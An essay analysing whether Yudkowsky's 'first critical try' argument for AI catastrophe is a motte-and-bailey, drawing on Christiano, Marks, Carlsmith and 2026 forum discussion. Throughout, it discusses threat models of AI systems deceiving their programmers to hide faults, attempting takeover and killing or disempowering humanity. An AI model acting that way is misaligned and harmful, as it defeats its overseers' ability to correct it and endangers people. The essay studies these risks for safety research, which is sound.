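# The motte-and-bailey charge against the no-retries argument for AI risk

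## The no-retries claim and the form of a motte-and-bailey charge

The no-retries argument is one of the best-known arguments for expecting a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), maintains that people must get it right the first time they build an AI system able to kill everyone, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. Paul Christiano, another researcher on AI risk, objected in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky often slides between this claim and a much stronger one, that people can learn nothing about the problem from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano accepts the first claim but thinks people can learn about the problem before that attempt.

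Some readers of the exchange call the pattern a motte-and-bailey, which means defending a modest claim under attack while otherwise relying on a bolder one. Yudkowsky answers that he never made the bolder claim. Who is right depends partly on the texts and partly on what someone making this charge has to show.

### The critical try

In this debate, alignment is the task of building an AI system whose choices people would survive. Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, separates what a system could do from what it chooses to do. Once a system could kill or disempower all humans if it tried, survival depends on whether it tries, and alignment aims to ensure that it does not. Yudkowsky sets a low standard for alignment in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI). He would accept a powerful system that carries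 out some enormous engineering task with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not ask for mathematical proof or a perfect match with human values.

A critical try is the first operation of an AI system capable enough that a failure of alignment could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Yudkowsky's examples include a system that can design working nanotechnology and one that can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. A failure that large is final because it leaves no one alive, or no one with any power, to study what went wrong and try again, as engineers do when a bridge falls down. Yudkowsky writes that if people could instead jump back four years every time an AGI destroyed everything, they would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed.

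The moment may involve more than one AI system. Carlsmith describes cases in which several systems could take over only by acting together, and others in which they disempower people through separate grabs for power within a short period. People may pass the point without noticing it. Surviving it once does not guarantee safety, since someone may then build a stronger system.

A critical try also differs from a deadline. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) explained the difference with an asteroid (ASI is artificial superintelligence). If people spot the asteroid early enough to launch one mission, see the result and launch another, they face a deadline. If their only defence is a shield close to the Earth, they face a critical try, because they find out whether the shield works only when the asteroid arrives. In the essay, Yudkowsky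 calls this property oneshotness or irretrievability and applies it to a project as a whole. His example is a shoe company, which can redesign its shoe many times even though its founders get one shot at the company.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Being able to retry the parts is therefore compatible with having no retry on the whole. How useful the retries on the parts are remains an open question, and three claims about it need separate names.

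| Claim | What it amounts to | For the parachute described below |
|---|---|---|
| No-retries claim | Nobody can repeat a failed critical try. What people can learn beforehand stays open. | True |
| Insufficiency claim | Earlier experiments teach something, but not enough to make the critical try likely to succeed. | Depends on the tests |
| Uselessness claim | Experiments and failures before the critical try teach nothing that helps with it. | False |

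Suppose an inventor plans to test a new kind of parachute by jumping with it herself. She can first drop weighted dummies from a plane as often as she likes. The no-retries claim holds for her own jump, because she can fall to her death only once. The uselessness claim fails, because she learns from the dummy drops that a seam tears at high speed and that the lines tangle, and she fixes both. The insufficiency claim depends on transfer, the degree to which lessons from the survivable trials carry over to the deadly one. Transfer may be limited here because she could kick, panic or pull the cord late, and a dummy does none of these.

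Some invented numbers show how much the insufficiency claim differs from the uselessness claim. Suppose the design has ten possible faults, each fatal and each independently present with a probability of one half. If she jumps without testing, her chance of surviving is about one in a thousand. Now suppose the dummies reveal any faults of eight of these kinds, and she repairs them. Two possible faults remain, so her chance rises to one in four. Testing has made her about 250 times more likely to survive, but she will still probably die.

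Let *p* be the chance that a critical try succeeds if nobody runs any experiments first, and *q* the chance after the experiments that people actually run. The uselessness claim amounts to *q* = *p*. The insufficiency claim is that *q* is larger than *p* but still low, say under one half. The no-retries claim doesn't determine either number, so an argument from it to a low *q* needs a further premise about how difficult the task is or how well the experimental results transfer to the critical try.

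Carlsmith's examples show that the no-retries claim settles little by itself. Someone who buys a bottle of water and takes a sip makes a critical try with respect to deadly poison, and will learn nothing from being wrong. Nobody worries, because poison is so unlikely. The moon landing was both hard and unforgiving, but it succeeded the first time because people had practised in conditions that were safer and similar enough. Carlsmith thinks a core part of the worry about AI is the belief that this kind of practice will not teach enough, and he treats that belief as separable from the need to succeed on the first critical try. In *Do we have a plan for the "first critical try" problem?*, a reader of *AGI Ruin* asked whether the data that non-critical tries presumably give is enough.

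The parachute analogy is misleading in one respect. If the inventor dies, other inventors can examine her parachute and improve on it. In the AI case, a failure would kill everyone, so nobody would be left to learn from it.

### Motte-and-bailey, equivocation and plain disagreement

In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, Nicholas Shackel (2005) took the term "motte-and-bailey" from a type of medieval castle. The motte is a stone tower on a mound, dark and damp but easy to defend. The bailey is the pleasant land around it, protected by little more than a ditch. People want to live in the bailey, but they withdraw to the tower under heavy attack and return when the attackers give up.

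Shackel was writing against postmodernist philosophy, and he thought that many of its doctrines worked this way. He named the simplest kind a Troll's Truism, a mildly ambiguous statement whose trivial, true reading makes an exciting, false one seem credible. He pointed to the sociologists Berger and Luckmann, who titled a book *The Social Construction of Reality* and remarked early in it that they meant the construction of belief. For Shackel, the mark of the manoeuvre is "systematic vacillation", in which its users exploit the bold doctrine but retreat to the dull one whenever somebody objects.

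The blogger Scott Alexander spread the idea well beyond philosophy, mainly through *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014). In one of his examples, which is close to this dispute, some people predict a technological "singularity" with certainty because, they say, the word only means a time when technology has become unimaginably different. The rest of the time, they use it to mean a specific scenario of runaway machine intelligence, which needs far more evidence.

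Equivocation is a narrower fault, the use of one expression in two senses within an argument. For example, someone might argue, "We get only one try at superintelligence. Nobody gets a hard thing right with only one try. So we will fail." In the first sentence, "one try" means one attempt at the deadly stage, with any amount of rehearsal before it. The second sentence is plausible only if "one try" means no rehearsal, because otherwise the moon landing would refute it. The argument fails because of this shift in meaning, even if its author never retreats from a claim.

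A motte-and-bailey does not need an ambiguous phrase. Someone might assert that laboratory experiments are worthless for alignment and, when challenged, reply that they only meant that the dead cannot try again. These are two different claims, with no ambiguous phrase linking them. Shackel made this point in a later post, *Motte and Bailey Doctrines* (2014), where he corrected readers who treated his term as another word for strategic equivocation. He also objected to calling a motte-and-bailey doctrine a fallacy, because a fallacy is a bad argument, while a doctrine is a body of propositions that people can use in many arguments, good and bad. The fallacy occurs when someone offers the reasons for the motte as if they were reasons for the bailey.

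Shackel thought critics may fairly accuse declared adherents of a doctrine who advance the bailey under cover of colleagues defending the motte. He placed the fault in the doctrine; if it lay in a single argument, combining one person's bold claim with another's cautious one would be unfair. His view is reasonable for a movement with a creed, but much less so for people who share one premise and differ over the rest. Christiano holds the no-retries claim as firmly as Yudkowsky does and expects to learn a great deal from experiments, so holding that claim is poor evidence of also holding the uselessness claim. If one AI pessimist dismisses all experiments and another says only that nobody can repeat the critical try, they disagree, and each should have to defend his or her own claim.

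### What the charge has to show

Someone who makes this charge against the no-retries argument therefore has to establish four things from what people wrote or said on record.

The accuser must show that one person made both the modest claim and the bold one, or that both appear in a text that several people signed together. A defender can answer this part of the charge by showing that the bold sentences come from an admirer, a hostile summary or a colleague who speaks only for himself. An accuser who prefers Shackel's wider rule, under which adherents of one doctrine answer for each other, must first show that the bold claim belongs to the doctrine they all profess.

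The charge also requires one wording to cover two claims of different strength. Shackel's general notion is looser, but Christiano's verb was "equivocates", and the suspect phrase is "first critical try". An accuser needs one passage in which the phrase means that nobody can try again after a failure and another in which it means something stronger. Christiano named the uselessness claim as the stronger one. A speaker who moves from the no-retries claim to the insufficiency claim without argument has done something similar, but the insufficiency claim is far less extreme, and evidence of that move alone does not prove Christiano's version. A defender can answer this point by showing that the speaker states the stronger claim separately, in its own words and with its own reasons. Those reasons may be bad, but critics can then attack them directly.

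Even if one phrase covers both claims, the charge fails if no conclusion depends on the bolder one. The accuser has to show that a conclusion the speaker actually draws depends on it. That conclusion might be, for instance, that the critical try will almost certainly end in disaster or that some line of research is not worth doing. The speaker can respond by pointing to a bridging premise, which carries the argument from the no-retries claim to the conclusion, provided the speaker has stated it and argued for it. If the bridging premise is doubtful, the argument is weak, but that does not make it a motte-and-bailey. The inventor's one chance in four shows that pessimism about the outcome does not require the uselessness claim, though contempt for all earlier testing would come much closer to requiring it.

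The last point to establish is a retreat, which is the hardest to document because it requires a sequence of dated statements. They must show the speaker relying on the bold claim, defending only the modest one when challenged, and later relying on the bold one again. *A Motte and Bailey Ambiguity* (2016), a post on a philosophy blog, describes two similar but innocent cases. In one, a person under attack falls back to the safer position and stays there. In the other, the person returns to the bolder position with a proper defence of it. Someone who stated the limits of the modest claim in the original text, before anyone objected, has not retreated by repeating them later. If the other three points hold but there is no retreat, the accuser may still have found an equivocation, which is a flaw in the argument but not evidence that the speaker evaded a challenge.

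Shackel believed that a motte-and-bailey diagnosis is always fatal to a doctrine. *A Motte and Bailey Ambiguity* gives good reasons to doubt that. How defensible a position is depends on who is defending it and with what resources, and philosophical positions ordinarily have a firm core with looser guesses around it. The fault lies in how someone uses the position in argument. So a successful charge against Yudkowsky would discredit a way of arguing but leave open whether experiments on weak AI systems help with dangerous ones.

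A speaker accused of a motte-and-bailey can reply that the critic is attacking a straw man, a cruder position than the one the speaker holds. Yudkowsky makes this reply in *Irretrievability*, where he complains that people hear his warning as advice to learn nothing from earlier AI systems. Alexander had called the motte-and-bailey the mirror image of the weak man, in which a critic argues with an opponent's silliest real ally instead of the opponent. The first trick makes a position easier to defend and the second makes it easier to attack, so people who know both terms constantly accuse each other. He advised them to drop the disputed words and argue about the propositions themselves.

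The straw-man reply also has to be proved. Whoever makes it must show that the critic attributed the uselessness claim to the speaker, that the texts the critic was answering contained only a weaker claim, and that the critic's objection fails against that weaker claim. A clarification from 2026 cannot by itself show that a critic misread a text from 2022. Both sides can also be wrong. If the speaker held the insufficiency claim all along but argued for it badly, the critic has misdescribed the speaker's position, and the speaker still needs to give a good argument for it.

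## Who has made the charge, and in what words

Christiano first made the charge in June 2022 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his response to Yudkowsky's newly published *AGI Ruin*. The post lists nineteen points of agreement and then a larger number of disagreements, the first of which is this charge. Other people have since repeated it, softened it or replaced one of its two claims, and most of them wrote about equivocating, conflating or downplaying. The term "motte-and-bailey" appears mainly in a 2026 comment thread, where people used it for more than one accusation.

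### Christiano's first disagreement

Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky "often equivocates" between the no-retries claim, that "you have to get alignment right on the first 'critical' try", and the uselessness claim, that "you can't learn anything about alignment from experimentation and failures before the critical try". Christiano agrees with the first but not the second, and calls the distinction very important.

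Christiano put both statements in quotation marks but cited no passage for either, and he warned at the start of the disagreements that he was mostly stating them without argument. The word "often" also makes the charge hard to check. Yudkowsky could have equivocated in comments and conversations as well as in *AGI Ruin*, so a close reading of that one text can't refute it. Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of equivocating but doesn't say that he retreats when somebody objects, so the accusation falls short of a full motte-and-bailey charge.

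He says the distinction matters because solving a scientific problem without learning from experiments and failures is incredibly hard. If the uselessness claim were true, deep pessimism would therefore be reasonable, and someone who began to assume the claim unnoticed would arrive at that pessimism without arguing for it.

Christiano thinks it is false because researchers already have things to work on. They have toy models of alignment failures, which are small artificial set-ups where an AI system goes wrong in a way that people fear a powerful one might. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system, they have standards they cannot yet meet, so they can tell whether they are making progress. They also have unanswered theoretical questions. He expects a lot of feedback about what works, along with ordinary research and development.

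Later in the list he argues that these lessons are likely to transfer because existing methods let developers keep training an AI system as its intelligence gradually rises, so it does not have to jump from low to high intelligence in one step. He thinks Yudkowsky assumes too confidently that the nature of AI will change a great deal.

Christiano thinks the lack of a retry is mostly a problem for institutions. A car maker whose brakes fail has to fix them before people will buy the car, but he expects that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until too late. He concludes that this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but doesn't have such a large effect on the scientific problem.

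Two of his agreements with Yudkowsky limit this optimism. In agreement 9, he says that people usually solve technical problems by fixing failures, and that they often settle disputes over method only when failures force them to. With AI, he expects them to be "unusually reliant on careful reasoning" for some of the highest-level questions. One such question is presumably whether a toy model resembles the real danger, since he says in disagreement 1 that people will not get clear evidence from reality about which analogies are right. Experiments can show which remedies work on the toy model, but people have to judge by argument whether those remedies will carry over to the real danger.

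In Agreement 18, Christiano says that no current plan for aligning AI is particularly likely to work without a lot of iteration and modification. As he describes it, people currently intend to learn about the problem if it turns out to be real. If the problem is severe and arrives quickly, he thinks they would be much better off starting with a plan that looks workable on paper, though they would still have to adapt it.

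In the earlier notation, Christiano's agreement 18 implies that *p*, the chance of success without experiments, is low, and in disagreement 1 he says that *q*, the chance after experiments, is higher. His hopes therefore depend on the difference, which explains why he objects so strongly to an argument that treats it as zero. But he gives no figure for *q* in these entries, and people could learn a lot from experiments and still probably fail. His remark about the scientific problem also counts against the insufficiency claim, but he supports that remark with little more than the examples above.

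Christiano makes related complaints in two further disagreements, and these are easier to check. One concerns point 13 of *AGI Ruin*. He reads Yudkowsky as arguing there that people will not see many AI problems in advance. For example, an AI system might hide its other faults by behaving well to deceive its programmers. Christiano replies that researchers can study such deception beforehand. If they fail to solve it, they die whatever else is wrong, and if they succeed, they can then study the other faults. He infers that the hiding makes no real difference to the overall chance of success. This assumes that enough time remains to deal with the other faults after deception is solved.

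The other complaint is that Yudkowsky doubts research on a technique will help because the technique does not immediately solve the problem. Christiano objects that future researchers can choose the details that make a method work, so showing that one version fails proves little. Interpretability is one of his examples. This accusation of hasty generalisation could be correct even if Yudkowsky always used "first critical try" in a single sense.

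### Marks's milder version, and the early replies

Sam Marks, then a graduate student in mathematics, had privately written his own list of disagreements with *AGI Ruin*. In a comment, he compared it with Christiano's list and noted the points that appeared on both. One was that the "first critical try" framing "downplays the importance of trial-and-error with non-critical tries". A commenter on *Irretrievability* quoted that sentence four years later. Marks evidently took his point to be the same as Christiano's, but his wording is a weaker charge, because a writer can downplay something without denying it or using a phrase in two senses.

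The milder charge, that Yudkowsky gave experiments too little weight, is harder to settle from the texts alone. A reader can check whether he ever wrote that experiments teach nothing, but judging whether he underrated them requires knowing how much weight they deserve, which depends on how well their results transfer. Marks rated experiments highly because AI systems may start to deceive people before they are any good at it, leaving some chances to catch them and try again. He used "equivocates" only for a different shift, from saying that alignment is hard to saying that nobody can solve it in the time available.

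When the old comment came up again in 2026, Marks restated his view in more detail. In his view, each level of AI capability carries some probability of an unrecoverable catastrophe, and he accepts that one could describe this by saying there will be critical tries. If *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the risks at successive levels, each given survival so far, then the chance of getting through them all is (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)…. Marks believes that preparation with weaker AI systems lowers these risks, and that a forecast that ignores this preparation will be substantially worse. The preparation includes alignment research on those systems, using them as research labour, and making the world harder to attack. How well it works depends on how much time people have, how well they use that time, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones.

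By then, Marks mainly complained that Yudkowsky often points out ways in which such preparation can fail but seldom engages with the best reasons for expecting it to succeed. Marks called this a quantitative disagreement that Yudkowsky's 2026 essay had done nothing to change. If Marks is right, Yudkowsky needs to provide a bridging premise about transfer or better defend the one he has.

Yudkowsky replied to Marks in 2022 but did not address the point about trial and error in that exchange. He asked why Marks had kept his list private, and worried that people feared the social reaction to open disagreement.

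A critical review of Christiano's list, written for a retrospective on 2022 posts on the forum LessWrong, dealt more directly with experiments. The reviewer divided researchers into two loose camps: "Prosers", who reproduce alignment problems in the laboratory and improve their designs by trial, and "Poets", who prefer to solve problems on paper before they appear in real systems. The reviewer leaned towards the Poets but thought that almost nobody in either camp considers the other's methods completely worthless.

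According to the reviewer, people will learn something as they build stronger AI systems, but perhaps not enough in time. Experiments are most valuable when a sound theory lets researchers extend the results to new conditions, and deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, lacks such a theory. An AI system could also perform well until one decisive moment and then act differently. Further training might correct it immediately afterwards, but the harm would already be irreversible. The reviewer added, in an argument Christiano had not addressed, that if rocket designers overlook something important, it is far more likely to make the rocket explode than to save fuel. The reviewer thus argued for the insufficiency claim without using the no-retries claim in place of evidence about transfer.

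Yudkowsky replied to the review, objecting to being classed as a Poet. He does not expect solutions on paper to work either. He thinks people cannot solve the problem by adjusting systems weak enough to be safe and hoping that their behaviour holds at dangerous levels, and that even with some safe, weaker tries, guessing the solution remains impossibly hard. He advised people to "back off and augment", meaning to stop and raise human intelligence before going on. This is an extreme form of the insufficiency claim. Yudkowsky allows for weaker tries and denies that they will lead to a solution, but he does not say in this reply that they teach nothing.

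### Analysis, disagreement and a "conflation"

Carlsmith analyzes the phrase in a June 2024 essay without accusing anyone. He distinguishes between what AI systems could do and what they choose to do. This distinction matters for learning because an AI system may try to seize power before it is strong enough to succeed, so a failure of alignment need not be final.

In quotations posted under *Irretrievability*, Carlsmith writes that people still learn from non-existential failures, and that they might catch AI systems attempting a takeover and learn from that. A failed takeover would be unusually informative because the system would have made the dangerous choice in earnest, but it would not show how a system behaves when it has a better chance of winning. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and posted the quotations, suspected that one of Carlsmith's sentences misrepresented the no-retries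 claim, but he admitted to relying on a vague memory of the essay. Another commenter read the same sentence as a conceptual clarification, which fits its wording better.

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised the matter with Yudkowsky directly. Commenters who discussed their exchange in 2026 reported that Shlegeris quoted Christiano's objection and argued that the AI systems at the critical try might not differ from earlier ones in the ways that matter. By one commenter's account, Yudkowsky's side thinks that a single relevant difference would probably be fatal, and Shlegeris would have to think either that it takes several or that each is unlikely.

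Suppose that a dangerous system might differ from its predecessors in ten important respects, each independently with a probability of one in ten. The chance of at least one difference is about 65 per cent, while the chance of three or more is only about 7 per cent. If each probability is one in fifty instead, the chance of at least one difference falls to about 18 per cent. Two people could therefore accept the no-retries claim, study the same experiments and still reach opposite conclusions because they assumed different numbers. Habryka found the exchange confusing and thought that the two men had partly talked past each other. Two other commenters saw it as ordinary disagreement. As they described it, Shlegeris was disputing how well lessons transfer, which does not require any claim about what Yudkowsky's words meant.

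Christiano's charge also spread in a looser form. In 2025 a forum commenter credited him with exposing a "conflation" between having to solve alignment on the first critical try and not being able to experiment at all. This changes the accusation, because the claim that people cannot experiment is cruder than the claim that their experiments teach them nothing. It is also plainly false, since researchers test AI systems every day. The commenter then quoted Christiano's entry in full, including its mention of Yudkowsky, but used it to question the premises behind other people's confidence as well. The same commenter had become more worried about AI risk because of recent experimental results, so was not dismissing the risk in general.

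Critics of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, have made other complaints. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the book offers vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies instead of evidence. That is a charge of unfalsifiability, and it could be correct even if the book never blurs two claims. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* explicitly raises a motte-and-bailey worry, but the motte there is the book's thesis that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die. The worry is that readers who accept this thesis may then be expected to accept Yudkowsky's whole way of thinking about the problem or, later and perhaps by other people, a huge regulatory apparatus. Sabien, who endorses what is evidently the same book, rejected a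 motte-and-bailey accusation because the remarks in question did not conflict with the book's position. He added that the behaviour of current AI systems, including deception and hacking, bears out MIRI's predictions, which is hard to reconcile with the view that nothing about weak systems is informative about alignment.

### The 2026 thread

The fullest discussion of who had accused whom, and of what, is in the comment thread under Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability*, published on 4 May 2026. Habryka started the discussion by posting passages from Christiano, Marks, Carlsmith and Shlegeris, all of which he thought attacked a straw man. One commenter guessed that these critics would "implicitly consider this post to be motte-and-bailey-ing", but none of the four passages, as the thread discusses them, uses the term.

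The commenter's reason for the guess also differs from Christiano's charge. The commenter argues that the essay shows only that AI safety could be an incredibly hard problem, whereas Yudkowsky seems to hold a far more extreme position. The bold claim is therefore that failure is close to certain, with no mention of what experiments teach. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* had treated a prediction of that kind as the motte. A reply in the thread defended Yudkowsky, saying that about twenty years ago he thought the problem could be incredibly hard, then spent a long time checking, and has explained elsewhere why he thinks it is. If those reasons exist and are strong enough to support his position, the essay is one part of a longer argument, and its narrower claim is not evidence of a retreat.

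A commenter applied the term "motte-and-bailey" to Christiano's words. On this reading, Christiano acknowledges the motte, the no-retries claim, and accuses Yudkowsky of moving to a bailey, the uselessness claim. The commenter was answering Habryka's complaint that the critics keep sliding away from the no-retries claim. The answer is fair on that point, because Christiano had said outright that he agreed with the claim. But Christiano never used the term, and the commenter's use of it adds a suggestion of evasion.

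A third use came from a commenter who was mainly defending the phrase "first critical try". The commenter called it "totally valid" to worry that Yudkowsky himself was using a motte-and-bailey, but wanted people to keep the defensible claim because it is true and important. Anyone who distrusts the phrase because of its history could propose another, which would help future discussions but would not settle the charge about past ones.

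The most careful version of the charge came from a commenter who avoided the motte-and-bailey metaphor. The commenter thought that *AGI Ruin* mostly does not equivocate in its wording, though it may a little in its emphasis. But the commenter recalled that Yudkowsky often seems to slide from the no-retries claim to the claim that it is very hard to learn much before the critical try, which might well be true but does not follow. The commenter was working from memory and was unsure whether Yudkowsky really does this often. Replacing "anything" with "much" turns Christiano's uselessness claim into something close to the insufficiency claim. This makes the charge more believable, because Yudkowsky openly holds a view of that kind, but less damaging, because he can answer it with an argument about transfer.

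Another participant went back to *AGI Ruin* and scored how far each of the four passages was a straw man. Christiano's got 25 per cent, for mild exaggeration, and the others got zero. The participant judged that Marks had summarised the text accurately, and that Carlsmith and Shlegeris had not claimed to summarise it. The percentages have no method behind them, but the participant sensibly compared each critic with the document that the critic was answering.

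None of these comments documents, with dates, a case in which Yudkowsky asserted the uselessness claim and then retreated to the no-retries claim when someone objected. Habryka said the new essay would at least make such a move harder, because readers could now quote it back at Yudkowsky. He also thought it would be good to hold Yudkowsky or others to account for any past equivocation, and he invited anyone who believed it had happened to "provide receipts".

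## What proponents wrote about learning before the critical try

Anyone who accepts Habryka's invitation to "provide receipts" has to look at what Yudkowsky and his colleagues wrote about learning from weaker AI systems. One early passage comes from a reply to Christiano, written six years before he made the charge.

### An exchange in 2016

In March 2016 Yudkowsky answered a comment by Christiano on Arbital, a website for explaining mathematics and AI alignment. The two disagreed about how to approach some problems that a safe AI system would have to handle. Yudkowsky wanted researchers to solve these problems themselves, because he did not expect a system to learn the solutions easily. Christiano wanted to set everything up as a learning problem first and then see which parts were hardest and most important. He hoped they could at least agree that experience would show which problems were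 hard.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *To the extent we can set*, replied that his main worry was whether anyone could test his disagreement with Christiano "before the mission-critical stage". He imagined two ways the tests might go. In the first, simple learning systems would go wrong, and Christiano would say that greater predictive power would fix them. Yudkowsky would answer that the world might still end before the fix arrived. In the second, toy models would learn a concept perfectly, and Yudkowsky would object that the test problems were the same as the training problems. Christiano would expect a superhuman intelligence to cope with larger differences between the two because it would generalise better. Yudkowsky would reply that everything depended on that assumption and nobody had tested it.

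Bayes' theorem can be used to measure how much someone could learn from such a test. Let *H* be the hypothesis that a method will still work at the critical try, and *E* a success with a toy model. A success multiplies the odds on *H* by P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*). If the toy model would probably succeed either way, this ratio is close to one. Suppose the chance of success is 90 per cent if the method will work later and 80 per cent if it will not. A success should then raise an even chance for *H* to about 53 per cent, which is a small gain in knowledge. For the uselessness claim to hold, the ratio would have to be one for every possible experiment before the critical try, but Yudkowsky was only nervous about the experiments that might settle one disagreement.

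Failures in the laboratory could still be more informative than successes, because a method that fails on a toy model may well fail on a powerful system too. Yudkowsky could therefore consistently worry about failures without being reassured by successes. In the imagined conversation, Christiano denies that the failures would carry over, because he expects greater predictive power to fix them.

Yudkowsky ended his reply to Christiano by saying that he was not against trying both approaches in parallel. He probably would not have said this if he thought the learning experiments were worthless, though it is one friendly sentence in a reply mostly about what could go wrong. In the same reply, he tentatively claims that such learning would be insufficient.

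### Point 3 of *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky introduces the "first critical try" in the third point of *AGI Ruin*, published in June 2022. "We can gather all sorts of information beforehand from less powerful systems", he writes, since people would survive their mistakes with these. The same sentence also contains the no-retries claim that once people run more powerful systems, they can no longer learn from errors that are catastrophic enough. The word "beforehand" suggests that he thought the information would have some bearing on the more powerful systems, though a very strict reader could object that it may be worthless for them.

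Christiano made the charge in response to this text, so the concession came before his criticism and cannot be a retreat from it. Yudkowsky could fairly have quoted the concession in 2026, when he complained that people took him to advise learning nothing from earlier systems.

Christiano's best evidence is the next sentence, where Yudkowsky says that the need to get things right on the first sufficiently critical try is where "practically all of the real lethality comes from". If practically all the danger came from having no second chance, how much people had learned before the first would hardly matter. A quick reader could easily conclude that earlier learning is useless, despite the concession one sentence earlier. A few lines later, Yudkowsky reduces his claim to "most of the lethality" and adds another source, that no authority can tell people which things they must get right.

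Yudkowsky supports the sentence with his thought experiment about jumping back four years after every disaster. This suggests a more modest reading, that the lack of retries is the source of the danger in the sense that unlimited retries would remove it. Oxygen is the source of house fires in the same sense, but its presence doesn't help predict which houses will burn.

His own numbers show that the thought experiment reveals little about a single attempt. A hundred years of four-year jumps allows twenty-five attempts. If each succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the rest, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)²⁵, which is about 93 per cent for *q* = 0.1 and nearly 100 per cent for *q* = 0.9. People would do better still if they learned from each disaster. Retries would therefore save a badly prepared world almost as surely as a well-prepared one, so the thought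 experiment gives no reason to think that the real world is badly prepared.

In point 4 Yudkowsky adds a deadline, because other developers will soon be able to build a dangerous system too, and he considers the deadline and the lack of retries separately. With a deadline but unlimited safe retries "on the full-powered system", he thinks humanity would still face a terrific threat by historical standards. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that practically all the lethality comes from the lack of retries. He thinks the threat would also be terrific by historical standards with one critical try and unlimited time. People could then run as many experiments on weak systems as they liked, so this is a strong form of the insufficiency claim, although he does not say that they would fail.

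The phrase "safe-but-useless" in point 5 could mislead anyone searching the text for the uselessness claim. Yudkowsky uses it to describe a trade-off, and gives a sponge as an example of a perfectly safe object. By "useless" he means unable to stop other people from building a dangerous AI system. A sponge cannot do that, and he thinks that no AI system weak enough to be safe could do it either. Researchers might still learn a great deal from such a system.

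### The leap from safe to dangerous conditions

In points 10 to 15, under the heading "The distributional leap", Yudkowsky explains why he doubts that lessons will carry over. The leap is an AI system's move from the range of situations in which developers train it, called the distribution, to situations unlike any of them.

Yudkowsky begins, in point 10, by arguing that nobody can align an AI system by letting it try to kill its operators and correcting it whenever it succeeds. Developers have to train it while it is too weak to do much harm, and its good behaviour has to last once it is powerful. Similarly, a cashier who has never stolen from a small till in front of a camera might still steal when left alone in the vault. Yudkowsky calls this shift the source of "a huge amount of lethality", which echoes point 3. The two statements fit together if the lack of retries is deadly because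 safe training may not carry over. Read this way, point 10 is a bridging premise that Yudkowsky states separately and argues for.

However, point 10 concerns what an AI system learns, while Christiano's uselessness claim concerns what people learn. If researchers train good behaviour into a small system and find that it vanishes in a slightly larger one, the training has failed to carry over, but they have learned something valuable about how training fails. So even if Yudkowsky is entirely right about training, people might learn a great deal from experiments.

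In points 12 and 13, he turns to what people can find out. He writes that problems of powerful systems "may fail to show up" in weaker ones, or may come back after a first repair. Knowing nothing else, he guesses that deception of the programmers falls roughly halfway along the order in which the problems of superintelligence naturally appear. By this rough estimate, about half of them would first appear after AI systems had begun to deceive. The estimate depends entirely on that guess, since the earlier deception appears, the more problems researchers will still have ahead of them.

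Yudkowsky accepts that researchers could deliberately produce later problems early. He writes that this "helps to the extent" that they foresee all the problems that will appear later, reproduce them, and find solutions in the laboratory that still work on the real system. He remarks that this "sounds possibly kinda hard". Accepting that such work might help is inconsistent with the uselessness claim.

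An invented example shows why he might still be gloomy. Suppose ten dangerous problems come after the first deceptive systems. For each one, researchers have a 90 per cent chance of foreseeing it, a 90 per cent chance of reproducing it if they foresee it, and a 90 per cent chance of finding a lasting solution if they reproduce it. Their chance of solving any one problem is then 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. If the problems are independent and each is fatal if unsolved, the researchers would solve about seven of the ten on average, but their chance of solving all ten and surviving would be only 0.729¹⁰, or about 4 per cent.

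Christiano answered point 13 in a separate entry on his list of disagreements, so he evidently thought its argument needed its own reply. That makes it harder to claim that Yudkowsky's pessimism rests on an ambiguous phrase.

Yudkowsky goes furthest in point 14. He writes that an AI system may first have a real option to kill its creators only when it is powerful enough to do so, and that people can produce only "an echo" of that situation in the laboratory. If they train a system against taking the option there, he expects the training to produce local patches that would break "with near-certainty" inside a superintelligence. He comes close to calling this one technique useless, but his prediction is about the trained system, and he does not say that the people running the experiment would learn nothing from it.

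The problems may also appear together. In point 15 Yudkowsky says that fast gains in capability are likely and may break many of the things that alignment depends on at once. He compares this to evolution, which selected human beings strictly for reproductive success. Farming did not immediately break the link between what people did and reproductive success, but much later people acquired contraception and a great deal of other technology in one very fast burst. If AI develops in the same way, a long record of good behaviour in weaker systems would be a poor guide to how stronger ones will behave. He expects the problems to appear together if the operators lack foresight, which implies that better foresight could reduce the overlap.

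### Metaphorical sigmoids

Yudkowsky also describes the kind of knowledge he thinks people will lack. In the preamble to *AGI Ruin*, he predicts that they will be "doing everything with metaphorical sigmoids on the first critical try". An artificial neural network passes signals through layers of simple units, each of which applies a formula, called an activation function, to its input. For the first few decades, most networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. Researchers later found that a much simpler formula, the ReLU, or max(*x*, 0), worked far better.

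Training sends corrections backwards through the layers, and each layer multiplies a correction by the slope of its activation function. The slope of a sigmoid is never more than 1/4, so after ten layers these slopes alone can shrink a correction to less than a millionth of its original size. The slope of max(*x*, 0) is exactly one for any positive input, so it does not shrink the correction. Although the better formula is simple, researchers took decades to discover and adopt it.

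Yudkowsky suggests that alignment has simple, robust solutions, as ReLUs were a simple, robust replacement for sigmoids in neural networks. He thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without it, he expects them to enter the critical try with complicated, fragile methods. This repeats the insufficiency claim, since networks with sigmoids did work to some extent and researchers learned from them. The comparison even supports the value of experiments, because researchers could find out how good ReLUs were by trying them on harmless networks.

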